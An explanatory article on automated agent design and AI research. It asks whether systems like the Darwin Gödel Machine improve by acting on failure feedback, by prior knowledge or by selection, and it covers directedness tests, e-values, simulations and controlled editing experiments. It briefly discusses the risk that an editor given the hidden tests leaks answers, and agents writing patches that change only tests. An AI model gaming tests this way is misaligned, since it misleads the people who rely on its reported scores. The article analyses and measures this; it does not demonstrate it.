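# Automated AI research and agent design: informed decisions or search

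## How automated systems design agents and run AI research, and three sources of their progress

Automated AI research is work on AI done by AI systems, such as rewriting the software around a language model, tuning the training of a new model, or taking a research project from question to paper. Automated agent design is the branch that deals with agents. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model act over many steps instead of answering once. A meta-agent is an AI system that designs or edits other agents. Most automated research systems propose a change, test it, keep it if it scores well, and repeat the process.

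Automated systems that design agents or run AI research often achieve higher scores over time. A system may have worked out what was wrong and fixed it, or it may have tried so many variants that a few were bound to work. Forecasting how fast these systems will improve requires knowing which happened, because the resources needed for a gain by trial and error depend on the number of trials, which understanding the problem can reduce.

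### The loop

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, call the common pattern "sample-evaluate-iterate" and write it as a ten-line algorithm. For example, suppose an agent answers passengers' questions about a town's buses. Its scaffold consists of a page of instructions, a tool that searches the timetables, and code that passes the answer on. The evaluator, the test that scores each version, is a set of 200 questions with known answers. The first version gets 120 of them right, or 60%.

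1. The system picks a parent from the archive, the stored set of earlier candidates and their scores. At first the archive holds only the starting version. Later on, the system usually favours high scorers, and some systems also favour parents with few offspring.
2. An editor, the model or agent that writes the change, receives the parent's code and usually some evidence of how the parent did. Here it reads the log of one failure: a passenger asked for the last bus on Sunday and the agent looked in the weekday timetable. The editor adds an instruction to check the day before opening a timetable.
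3. The system runs the changed agent, the child, on the test. Some children never get this far because the edit broke the code.
4. The evaluator scores the child. It now answers 10 questions that the parent got wrong, and it gets 6 wrong that the parent had right, perhaps because the new instruction makes some replies so long that they hit a length limit. The net score change, failures repaired minus correct answers broken as a share of all tasks, is 4 questions in 200, or +2 points.
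5. The system keeps the child or discards it, and goes back to the archive for another parent.

Agent-design loops differ in when they select agents. Some add a new agent to the archive only if it meets a threshold. The version that El and colleagues describe adds every new agent to the archive and selects later, when it chooses which earlier agents to show the meta-agent and which single agent to deploy.

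Four families of system use some form of this loop. Agent design systems edit an agent's scaffold. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a fixed meta-agent writes new agents as programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents edit their own code. Code evolution systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keep the versions that score well. In automated model training systems, such as autoresearch, an agent changes the code that trains a model, runs the training and keeps changes that improve the result. End-to-end research agents carry out a whole project, from choosing a question to running experiments and writing the paper, and the evaluator may be a reviewer's judgement instead of a benchmark.

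### Prior knowledge, use of feedback and selection

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) lists four possible explanations for a self-modifying agent's rising performance: edits that target the failure shown to the editor, edits that would have helped whatever the failure was, selection that keeps variants that happen to work, and an editor that produces working variants more often. The second and fourth both depend largely on abilities the editor had before the run began, although an agent that edits itself can also gain skill during the run. Grouping these two together leaves three sources of progress: targeted edits, selection, and the editor's general ability.

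Prior knowledge is what the model brings to a proposal from its training or its prompt, before it sees any results from the current run. For example, a language model has trained on a lot of text about public transport, so if it is asked to improve a bus agent, it might well suggest checking the day of the week before it has seen the agent fail.

Use of feedback is the extent to which results from the current run improve the next proposal. If the editor wrote its Sunday instruction because the log showed an agent reading the weekday timetable, feedback contributed to that proposal. For this to happen, the log must contain the cause of the failure, the editor must find it there, and the cause must lie in something the editor can change. A diagnosis doesn't help if the underlying model cannot do the arithmetic of a connection between two buses and the editor may change only the instructions.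 In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that diagnosing failures narrows the search for improvements. They also report that existing systems mostly cannot turn a diagnosis into a change of structure. A diagnosis step in a system's design is therefore weak evidence that feedback drives its progress.

Selection means keeping the candidates that scored best, whatever led to them. If the editor had written thirty different instructions and the one about Sundays scored highest, its being about Sundays need not explain the gain.

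An informed decision is a choice that depends on relevant knowledge or evidence and does better on average than a choice made without it. That knowledge can come from the current run or from what the system knew beforehand. For example, a meta-agent might write a hundred bus agents from the same starting prompt without ever seeing a score. Its proposals are uninformed by the run, since the hundredth makes no use of the previous ninety-nine, but they are well informed by what the meta-agent already knows about buses and programming. Most of the agents will run, and most will search a timetable, whereas a hundred versions made by randomly changing characters in the code would mostly crash.

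The two senses are easy to confuse. An experiment in which feedback makes no difference shows that the system learned nothing from its results, but not that its proposals were random. Sensible proposals show that the model has knowledge of the field, though it may have produced them without using anything that happened in the run.

### Campbell's blind variation and selective retention

The contrast between search and insight is older than these systems. In a 1960 paper on what he called blind variation and selective retention, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works like other ways of gaining knowledge. In his account, a person generates many candidate ideas without knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps those that fit. *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *Without Miracles* (1995), quotes Campbell's claim that the process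 is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Campbell reasoned, almost as a matter of logic, that people who go beyond existing knowledge cannot know what lies there. Their first steps are therefore a "fumbling in the dark", and they can identify the good ones only in hindsight.

Cziko recognizes that this wording risks making the theory true by definition, so that no evidence could count against it. He thinks the bolder version is testable, because one can at least imagine knowledge arising in some other way. Campbell kept widening the scheme. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell extend it beyond biology to phenomena of fit in general.

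A blind search can be systematic, as when a thief tries every PIN from 0000 to 9999 in order. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) concedes that he wrongly equated blind with random in his earlier work as the theory's most active defender. Campbell never required the variations to be random, and he later tried out the word "unjustified" in place of "blind". For Simonton, the degree of blindness depends on how much a person knew about an idea's usefulness before testing it. His scale for this knowledge runs from 0 for ignorance through about 0.5 for an educated guess to 1 for full expertise. Most edits to an agent fall somewhere in the middle. A programmer who adds the check for the day of the week expects it to help but can't say whether it will add one point or three, and it may even lower the score once broken answers are counted.

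The problem also limits how much anyone can learn from a trial. Cziko compares a thief guessing a PIN with a farmer looking for the best dose of fertiliser. Each wrong PIN rules out one number in 10,000 and gives the thief no hint about the rest, but a farmer who gets a better harvest with more fertiliser has reason to try adding still more. An agent-design system that receives only a pass or fail on one hard task is in the thief's position, while one that receives 200 separate outcomes with logs is much closer to the farmer's. Some systems that make no use of feedback may have received little useful feedback.

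The standard objection to Campbell is that human guesses are clearly guided. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, give the example of an astronomer, whose new conjecture is usually about asteroids and not about steroids. They accept that guesses are guided and attribute this to heuristics, rules of thumb that restrict the guesses. People retained most of these heuristics, on their account, from earlier and blinder trials. For example, a chemist puzzled by one compound looks first at similar compounds because that has worked before.

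A language model's prior knowledge fits this description closely. Training on human text gives the model the results of many trials that other people made, so a proposal that looks inspired may be a fix that programmers have known for years. Cziko makes a related point that copying a program to a second computer gives that computer a new ability without any trial and error, but the copying only passes on knowledge that somebody created earlier through trial and error.

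Gabora (2013) raises a different objection, based on Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Each sketch changed the criteria by which Picasso judged the next one, so the sketches were not competing alternatives to select from. This objection is weaker for the loop described above, where the benchmark usually stays the same throughout. It still applies to the proposals, because an editor that has seen thirty earlier attempts draws its next one from a different distribution. Calculations that treat attempts as independent draws are therefore only roughly accurate.

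Real systems fall between blind search and fully informed decisions. Proposals written by a language model never vary as blindly as genes do, but these systems still need an evaluator because they can't foresee the effect of every edit.

### What selection can do alone

Selection without insight can look like foresight. Stein and Lipton retell a confidence trick that the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the touting pyramid. A swindler tells half the gamblers on a mailing list that team A will win next week and the other half that it will lose. He then drops everyone who received the wrong prediction and repeats the trick on the rest. If the list starts with 1,024 names, after ten weeks one gambler will have received ten correct predictions in a row and will probably pay for the eleventh. Someone who reads only the family tree of a winning agent, in which every ancestor comes with a plausible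 reason for its edit, is in much the same position as that gambler.

Suppose the true effects of edits to the bus agent follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, so that half of the edits do harm and about two thirds have effects within 2 points of zero. A single edit gains nothing on average, but the expected gain from the best of 10 edits is 3.1 points. It rises to 5.0 points with 100 edits and 6.5 with 1,000. These figures are the expected maximum of 10, 100 and 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution (1.54, 2.51 and 3.24) multiplied by the standard deviation of 2.

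The expected best grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, so returns diminish quickly. If an editor's edits vary twice as widely but still average zero, the expected best doubles for any number of attempts.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how many edits a piece of knowledge saves. If the knowledge raises the average edit from zero to +1 point without changing the spread, the expected best of 10 edits rises to +4.1. An editor without that knowledge needs about 30 edits to match it.

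An archive makes selection much more powerful, because each round can start from the winner of the last. The expected best of 50 edits to a single parent is +4.5 points. If the same 50 edits are split into five rounds of ten, each building on the previous winner, the expected total gain is +15.4 points. This calculation generously assumes that the effects add up and that their spread does not shrink as the easy faults disappear. Still, repeated selection produces steady improvement over many rounds even when earlier results do not inform the proposed edits, and an observer might mistake that improvement for learning.

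Real evaluators are noisy, which the discussion so far has ignored. In the Sunday edit, sixteen answers changed between parent and child, ten for the better and six for the worse, for a net gain of four questions, or 2 points. If each change had been a coin toss, the net count would have a standard deviation of four questions (the square root of 16), so the measured gain is no larger than the noise.

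If the true effects and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, the square root of 2² + 2². The edit that scores best out of 100 then appears to gain about 7.1 points, but its expected true gain is about 3.5 points.

| Edits tried | Expected best with exact scores | Apparent best with noisy scores | True expected gain of the apparent best |
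| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | +3.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| 100 | +5.0 | +7.1 | +3.5 |
| 1,000 | +6.5 | +9.2 | +4.6 |

Half of the apparent lead is luck, because the top-ranked edit usually owes its place equally to a good effect and to favorable noise. In general, the share of the lead that is real equals the variance of the effects divided by the combined variance of effects and noise. Noise inflates the reported gain and also makes the system pick the wrong edit, so the real gain from 100 attempts drops from 5.0 points to 3.5.

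The usual remedy is a held-out test, a set of tasks withheld from both the editor and the selection step. El and colleagues report scores on both selection and held-out questions for the agents that their meta-agent designed. They tried three ways of choosing which earlier agents to show the meta-agent, on four question-answering benchmarks with three runs each. On the questions used for selection, the best agents averaged 55.0, 60.0 and 60.3 under the three methods. On fresh questions from the same benchmarks, they averaged 52.2, 55.9 and 55.2. Scores fell by 8 to 11 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, but hardly fell on the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP. The fresh questions may also have been harder, so luck in selection may not explain the whole drop.

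A held-out test corrects the estimated size of a gain but doesn't show what produced it. In the worked example, the 3.5-point improvement would hold up on any number of fresh questions, even though no knowledge about buses produced it.

### Tests that can separate the sources

Selection's contribution is the easiest to measure, provided the developers publish their failures. It is the difference in quality between the average candidate and the one the system kept. He recommends reporting the quality of candidates both before and after screening, since screening improves the returned agent by discarding bad candidates. If the average edit gains nothing and the retained edit gains four points, the gain came from selecting among varied edits, although prior knowledge may still have determined how good the best edits could be.

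Separating prior knowledge from use of feedback requires an intervention in the loop. One way is to show the editor a failure drawn at random from all the parent's failures, then check whether the child repairs that failure more often than the others. The difference is called directedness. An editor that relies only on prior knowledge should repair a given failure no more often when it has seen that failure. Directedness misses useful feedback when a single bug causes every failure, because a good diagnosis then repairs them all equally and the difference is zero.

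A harsher intervention is to falsify the feedback, for instance by marking right answers as wrong or giving the editor the log of an unrelated task. If the final score hardly changes, the true feedback cannot have contributed much to it. If the score drops, the drop may overstate what true feedback adds, because false feedback can itself do harm. Adding a neutral condition, in which the editor receives no evidence, helps separate that harm from the benefit of true feedback.

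Experimenters can also remove the memory. El and colleagues showed their meta-agent the same seven starting agents at every step, so that each new design was an independent attempt, and compared the results with those of a meta-agent that saw its earlier designs. This comparison isolates the value of the accumulated record, because the meta-agent without memory still draws on all its prior knowledge and the best design is still selected at the end.

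Measuring the contribution of prior knowledge requires replacing the proposer with random mutation, a classical optimisation algorithm that has no knowledge of the field, or a weaker language model. The comparison is valid only with a matched budget, meaning that each method gets the same money, time or number of evaluations. In the table's example, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds about two points without any change in the quality of the proposals, so a proposer given ten times as many attempts will look better informed than it is.

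Reading the logs requires no intervention, and it is often the only option for outsiders. Logs can show whether an agent went back to an earlier result before choosing its next experiment, or repeated something that had already failed. The reasons an agent writes down are weaker evidence. Stein and Lipton describe a scientist who guesses a theory by luck and then makes up a justification for her peers. A language model can similarly produce a fluent rationale for almost any edit. As He points out, an agent can also name a cause in its diagnosis and then make an edit that repairs nothing.

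Expert judgement matters most for end-to-end research, where no benchmark scores the choice of a question. Experienced researchers can assess research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, from the plans an agent makes before any results come in. Their assessments are less reliable when based on finished papers. If the developers ran the agent fifty times and submitted the best manuscript, reviewers need to know about the other forty-nine runs to judge the agent fairly.

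## A randomised test of edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported that it raised its score on a standard programming benchmark from 20% to 50%, and they published the logs of their runs. DGM usually picks at random which failure to show its editor, so He could use the logs to test whether the edits were directed at the failures that prompted them.

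The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this about a real coding agent, so DGM tests each rewrite on a benchmark and keeps an archive of agents, modelled on Darwinian evolution.

### How the system makes an edit

Every run started from one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running shell commands and a tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. Only the scaffold around the model changed during a run. Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, which contains real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and on Polyglot, which contains programming exercises in several languages. Each run made 80 attempts at a new agent, and each attempt followed the same steps.

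1. The system samples a parent from the archive. An agent with score s and c working children gets the weight 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c). An agent that scores 50% and has no children has a weight of 0.5, while one that scores 20% has a weight of 0.05. Once the better agent has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1.
2. The system picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. On SWE-bench it sometimes substitutes a general goal that the designers wrote, such as preventing empty patches (answers that change no code).
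3. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of the failed task, along with the agent's code, its attempted patch and the results of tests that the agent never saw. The prompt asks for one improvement that is not specific to any issue or repository, and o1 writes it up as a feature request.
4. A coding agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet implements the request. Normally this is the parent, which edits its own code. It receives the request but not the failed task.
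5. The child attempts 10 tasks, and if it does well enough it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that scores above 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to a total of 200 tasks. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, including those that score below their parents.

### Reported gains and ablations

On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the full benchmark was no harder for it. The best agent probably scored lower on the full benchmark partly because it was selected for its score on the smaller set.

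Much of the gain was still real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although that run never used Polyglot tasks. That agent's scaffold also worked with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raising the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run transferred less well, adding only about one point on Polyglot with either Claude model. The successful edits were mostly sensible engineering, such as a tool that replaces part of a file and a check that makes the agent try again if its patch changes only the tests.

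Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a component removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent edits every descendant | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper concludes that sustained progress needs both self-editing and open-ended exploration, meaning that the system keeps an archive of earlier agents and can return to any of them, even a mediocre one. But removing the archive also removes selection, because each working child then replaces its parent even if it scores worse. Always choosing the best agent restores selection but not open-ended exploration, and it recovers 16.7 of the 27 points that the system loses on SWE-bench without an archive. On these figures,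 most of the archive's benefit comes from not losing good agents.

The figures are weak evidence for any fine ranking of the versions, because Zhang and colleagues report only one SWE-bench run of each. They repeated only the full system, and only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each version had the same number of attempts, but the full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-editing and without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

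Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran a better controlled comparison of ways to search for scaffold edits. They gave each method twelve runs and the same number of test evaluations, then scored the final agents on held-out tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Polyglot, the starting agent scored 57.4% and the three search methods ended between 60.4% and 65.2%. The standard deviation between runs of the same method was about 4 points, so a gap of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

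None of DGM's ablations withholds the failure log from o1. The ablations show which parts of the loop matter for the final score, but not whether reading about a failure led to a better edit.

### Why the random choice matters

If o1 would have made the same proposal whichever failure it had read, then the target, the failure it did read, is just one of the parent's failures chosen at random. The target and the other failures are then exchangeable, and the child should repair the target as often as it repairs the others. Differences in difficulty don't bias this comparison, because every failed task had the same chance of becoming the target. If the system had chosen targets by another rule, such as preferring near misses, it might have repaired them more often just because they were easier.

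He took the idea from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück. They wanted to know whether contact with a virus makes bacteria resistant or whether resistant mutants arise without it and then survive it. They grew many separate cultures, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. If the virus caused resistance, the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors. But the numbers varied enormously, because in a few cultures a mutant had appeared early and multiplied before the virus arrived. He likewise asks whether edits respond to the condition that later selects them, but he answers the question with a random draw instead of the variation between cultures.

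For a single edit, let Y be 1 for each task that the child solves and 0 for each task that it fails. He writes directedness as the average of d over many edits, and the net score change as Δ:

d = Y(target) − average of Y over the parent's other failures

Δ = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) / number of tasks

For example, suppose a parent attempts 20 tasks and fails 10. Its child repairs 2 of those 10 and breaks 1 task the parent had solved. The net score change is 1/20, or +5 points, whichever failure o1 had read. If the target is one of the two repaired tasks, d is 1 − 1/9, or +0.89. If it is not, d is 0 − 2/9, or −0.22. By chance alone, the target is repaired with probability 2/10, or 0.2, so d averages zero.

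One edit proves nothing, so He combines the results of the edits in an e-value, which is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1. On each edit, the gambler bets that the child will repair its target, at odds that are fair if the target is irrelevant. In the example, a bet size of 0.5 multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.4 if the child repairs the target and by 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.9 if it doesn't. If the target is irrelevant, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.

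If the target never matters, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An e-value of 20 is therefore treated as equivalent to the usual 5% significance level. The test averages the winnings over 20 bet sizes so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. This method suits DGM because the result of each edit affects which parents the system picks later. Many ordinary tests assume that the edits are independent, but this one only requires the gambler's odds to be fair at each step, given everything that came before.

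### What the logs contain

The public logs cover six runs: the full system, the version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive, each on both benchmarks. He found 145 edits in which the system had drawn a task at random and the child agent worked and later attempted that task.

The children repaired 12 of the 145 targets, against 16.4 expected by chance. They repaired 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The e-value is 0.15, so the gambler lost 85 cents of the dollar. In the full system's run on SWE-bench, which produced the headline result, none of the 23 eligible edits repaired its target, against 2.8 repairs expected by chance.

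He calculates that the sample was large enough to detect a true advantage of 6 points with probability 0.72, 8 points with probability 0.89 and 10 points with probability 0.96. An advantage of 10 points would mean that reading about a failure roughly doubled the chance of repairing it. The data make so large an effect very unlikely, but they are compatible with an advantage of a point or two.

Diagnoses also showed no sign of helping with other tasks of the same type, although an edit prompted by a failure in Rust, for instance, could fix how the agent runs Rust tests. The children's advantage on other failures in the target's language was 6.0 points, close to the 5.4 that chance predicts, and on SWE-bench they had no advantage on other failures in the same repository. Narrow edits showed no effect either. Among the children that repaired exactly one failure, 6 repaired the target, close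 to the 5.1 that chance predicts.

The result also bears on cheating. Because o1's input included the hidden tests, its proposals could in principle have contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. If such leaks had been common, the children would have repaired their targets unusually often.

The proposals are generic. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 was given three different failures, from two repositories and two parents, and each time it proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. He also measured how similar each proposal's text was to its target failure and to another of the same parent's failures. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the proposal was closer to its target 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

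Every working child given the designers' goal of preventing empty patches produced fewer of them, and every working child given their goal of not overrunning the model's context did so less often. But the context goal also led to more broken children, and over all attempts He found no clear evidence that either goal raised the chance of getting a working child with the intended improvement. Although the designers had named the faults correctly, edits with their goals changed the score by an average of +0.34 points, about the same as the +0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnosis.

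### Can selection alone produce the rising score?

A typical edit in the full SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average score change was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2, across the 39 children that He could compare with their parents. As the previous section explained, selection can make steady progress from edits like these even if they gain nothing on average.

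He simulated the three SWE-bench runs to see whether it could have done so here. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero. He used the logs to set the spread of the effects, the noise in the scores and the share of child agents that work, and he chose parents by DGM's rules. He ran each simulation 2,000 times and recorded the highest score in the archive each time.

| SWE-bench run | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Range of the middle 90% |
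| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed editor | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

The ranges for the full system and the fixed editor overlap heavily. If the simulation is roughly right, repeated runs of a single version could easily differ by 11 points, the gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to self-editing.

He describes the simulation as a check that selection is sufficient, since its inputs come from the same runs that it reproduces. The fit is least informative for the run without an archive. He attributes all the variation in that run to noise, so its simulated edits have no effect, while those in the full run have a true spread of 6.4 points. If the edits without an archive had varied that much, a random walk of 25 of them would have peaked about 20 points above the starting score on average. The real run peaked only 3 points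 above it, so the lack of selection cannot fully explain that run's failure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one bad edit makes the next improvement harder, an effect that the simulation leaves out.

We also can't conclude from the logs that the average edit gains nothing. With 39 children and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to +3. Even a small positive average would add up over many generations. At +1.1 points per edit, ten successive edits would gain 11 points before any selection, more than a third of the reported improvement.

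The simulation also takes the spread of the edits as given, so it is not evidence against a large contribution from prior knowledge. Without that knowledge, few edits would raise an agent's score by 6 points or more.

### Self-editing produces more working agents

He did find one clear difference between self-editing and a fixed editor. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts in the full system produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the initial agent edited every descendant. On Polyglot the figures were 75% and 23%. The SWE-bench gap appeared almost entirely in the second half of the run, when self-editing rose from 43% to 55% and the fixed editor fell from 42% to 23%. One plausible reason is that the initial agent can only overwrite whole files, which becomes riskier as its descendants' code grows.

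Producing more working agents gives the system more candidates to select from. In the simulation, the full system beats the fixed editor by 7 points at the median, although the average edit is equally useless in both and the spread is nearly the same. This advantage is limited because 43% of attempts already produce working agents at the start, so even a perfectly reliable editor could produce only about 2.3 times as many per attempt.

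Self-editing alone isn't enough. The version without an archive also edits itself, but Zhang and colleagues report that only 32.5% of its attempts on SWE-bench kept the ability to edit code, the same share as with the fixed editor. An agent that must build on its latest version can inherit a fault that makes it worse at editing. With an archive, the system can go back to an earlier version that works better.

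Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent which scores higher on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. The logs support this for the reliability of edits but not for their quality. Edits by higher-scoring parents did not raise the score by more, and if anything raised it by less. The abstract of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a later system of the same kind, also reports a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. This may be partly because DGM never improves how it diagnoses problems. As *Hyperagents* (2026) points out, a fixed, handwritten mechanism generates DGM's instructions for self-improvement, so an agent that has become a much better programmer still gets its ideas from the same o1 prompt.

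### When a good diagnosis shows no directedness

As the previous section noted, even a correct diagnosis shows no directedness when all of an agent's failures share one cause. The same is true when no edit can reach the causes, for instance because Claude 3.5 Sonnet simply can't solve the failed tasks. He derives a formula for expected directedness that covers both cases:

D = (1 − r) × a × s × [Σ πₑ(1 − πₑ) − π₀ Σ πₑqₑ]

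Here πₑ is the share of failures that come from an editable cause e, and π₀ is the share with no editable cause. If the target has an editable cause, the editor removes that cause with probability a. Otherwise it acts from habit and removes cause e with probability qₑ. Removing a cause has probability s of fixing each failure that came from it, and any edit has probability r of fixing a failure for unrelated reasons.

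The formula becomes simpler if there are k editable causes, all equally common, and the editor's habits favour none of them. The part in brackets is then the share of failures within reach multiplied by (1 − 1/k). For an editor that is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), with r = 0.05, this gives the following values:

| Failures within reach | Editable causes | Chance that removing the cause fixes the task (s) | Expected directedness |
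| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.8 | +24 points |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1 | +3 points |
| 17% | 2 | 0.8 | +5 points |
| 17% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The 17% is He's estimate of the share of failures in the full SWE-bench run that show a measurable sign of a scaffold problem, either an empty patch or an overrun context. An edit might also have fixed some of the other failures. If there is only one cause that an edit can fix, directedness is zero however common that cause is, because the editor in this model makes the same repair whatever it reads.

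The interval in He's test ends at +2 points, so the logs are hard to reconcile with an editor that solved the tasks by accurately diagnosing several common faults. They fit better with a low value of s, where each fix removes one obstacle but the task remains too hard. For example, a better search tool may lead the agent to the right file, but the agent still writes the wrong patch.

The repeated proposal for line-by-line editing suggests a shared cause, since the starting agent did have a crude editing tool. But o1's prompt contained the agent's full code, so o1 could have spotted the crude tool without reading about any failure. The directedness test cannot distinguish proposals prompted by failures from proposals prompted by the code.

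DGM also makes it hard to preserve a specific diagnosis, because the prompt asks o1 for a general improvement and the agent that implements it never sees the failure. He replies that a general edit which removes the cause of a failure should still repair that failure more often than other failures, unless they all share the cause. That is right in principle, but details can get lost at each step. One log may also be too little evidence for a diagnosis. In simulations, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) finds that comparative evidence reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis and makes a successful fix more likely. The measure can detect directedness when it is present, as it did in He's own controlled studies, where the editor saw the failed question and the correct answer.

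The logs come from one system, which used two models from 2024, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may get much more out of a failure log. He's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, with no known reply or independent replication, although the logs and analysis scripts are public.

A more direct experiment would be to give o1 the agent's code, with the failure log in some runs and without it in others, and compare the resulting edits. This would be cheaper on Polyglot, where Zhang and colleagues put the cost of testing one agent on 60 tasks at about $5 with o3-mini, compared with $350 on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

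## Experiments that change the feedback an AI system receives

If an editor bases its changes on feedback, different feedback should lead to different changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, the editor always read a true account of a failure, so the logs only allow comparisons between one real failure and another. In other experiments, researchers removed, shuffled or reversed the feedback and checked whether the system behaved differently.

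A careful experiment also includes an edit to the feedback that shouldn't change the answer, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Suppose the editor of the bus agent proposes a new fix when someone replaces the log of the Sunday failure with another log. We learn little from this if the editor also proposes a new fix when someone only reformats the dates.

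Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, made both kinds of edit. In each search, they gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20 trials to find good settings for fine-tuning a neural network that approximates the solutions of physical equations. At several points, they shuffled the scores among the combinations of settings already tried and asked for the next proposal. As a control, they kept the scores the same but wrote them in scientific notation (1.29e-2 instead of 0.0129). In all 18 searches, shuffling changed the next proposal more than the control did, typically by about as much as completely changing one of the twelve settings. Changing the notation had no more effect than repeating the request unchanged.

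The proposals therefore depended on the scores, but also heavily on prior knowledge. Before the model had seen any score, its typical first proposal beat about 92% of the randomly chosen settings for the same problem. Chan and Mora Jimenez point out that their test doesn't show whether the model responded rationally to the scores, or whether its response improved the final result. To find out, an experimenter has to carry out the altered proposals and score them.

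### Repairing the failure but lowering the score

He did this in two controlled studies with small open models. In the first study, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, answered 180 reasoning questions by following a short page of instructions. The same model then acted as editor and rewrote the page after seeing one randomly chosen question it had answered incorrectly, its response, and the correct answer.

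The clean starting page had three lines of sensible instructions and scored 79.4%. The other added three wrong rules, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and scored 53.3%. The experimenter had planted these rules, and so knew what a good diagnosis would find.

These edits were clearly directed at the failure the editor was shown, unlike those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Starting from the clean page, the revised agents repaired 51.9% of the failures that the editor had seen and 27.4% of the others. With the planted rules, they repaired 60.7% and 24.4%, respectively. One editor copied the answer to its question into the instructions, but excluding that case barely changes the result.

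Even so, the revisions lowered the clean page's score by an average of 19.0 points. They raised the score of the page with planted rules by 5.4 points.

| | Clean page | Page with planted rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures before the edit | 37 | 84 |
| Correct answers before the edit | 143 | 96 |
| Failures repaired, on average | about 10 | about 21 |
| Correct answers broken, on average | about 44 | about 11 |
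| Average score change | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

The share of correct answers an edit can break without a net loss depends on how many failures there are to repair. If an agent fails F of N tasks and an edit repairs a share ρ of the failures, there is no net loss or gain if it breaks a share ρF/(N − F) of the correct answers. Edits to the clean page repaired 28% of its failures, so their break-even share was 0.28 × 37/143, or about 7%, but they broke 31% of its correct answers. Edits to the page with planted rules had a break-even share of about 22% and broke 11%.

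The margin shrinks as an agent improves. An agent that answers 171 of the 180 questions correctly (95%) has 9 failures left. An edit that repairs 28% of those failures must break less than 1.5% of the correct answers to be worth keeping. A system can therefore make slower progress even if it diagnoses failures as well as before, because fewer failures remain to be repaired and each edit puts more correct answers at risk.

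About 58% of the broken answers on the clean page hit the length limit, came in the wrong format or lacked a final answer line, so most of the damage had little to do with reasoning. One line of the original instructions controlled length and format. Scores fell by 4.9 points on average when a revision kept this line and by 26.0 when it rewrote the line. Editors given a page with a planted rule usually changed the rule they suspected and left this line alone, while editors given the clean page had nothing obvious to remove and usually rewrote everything.

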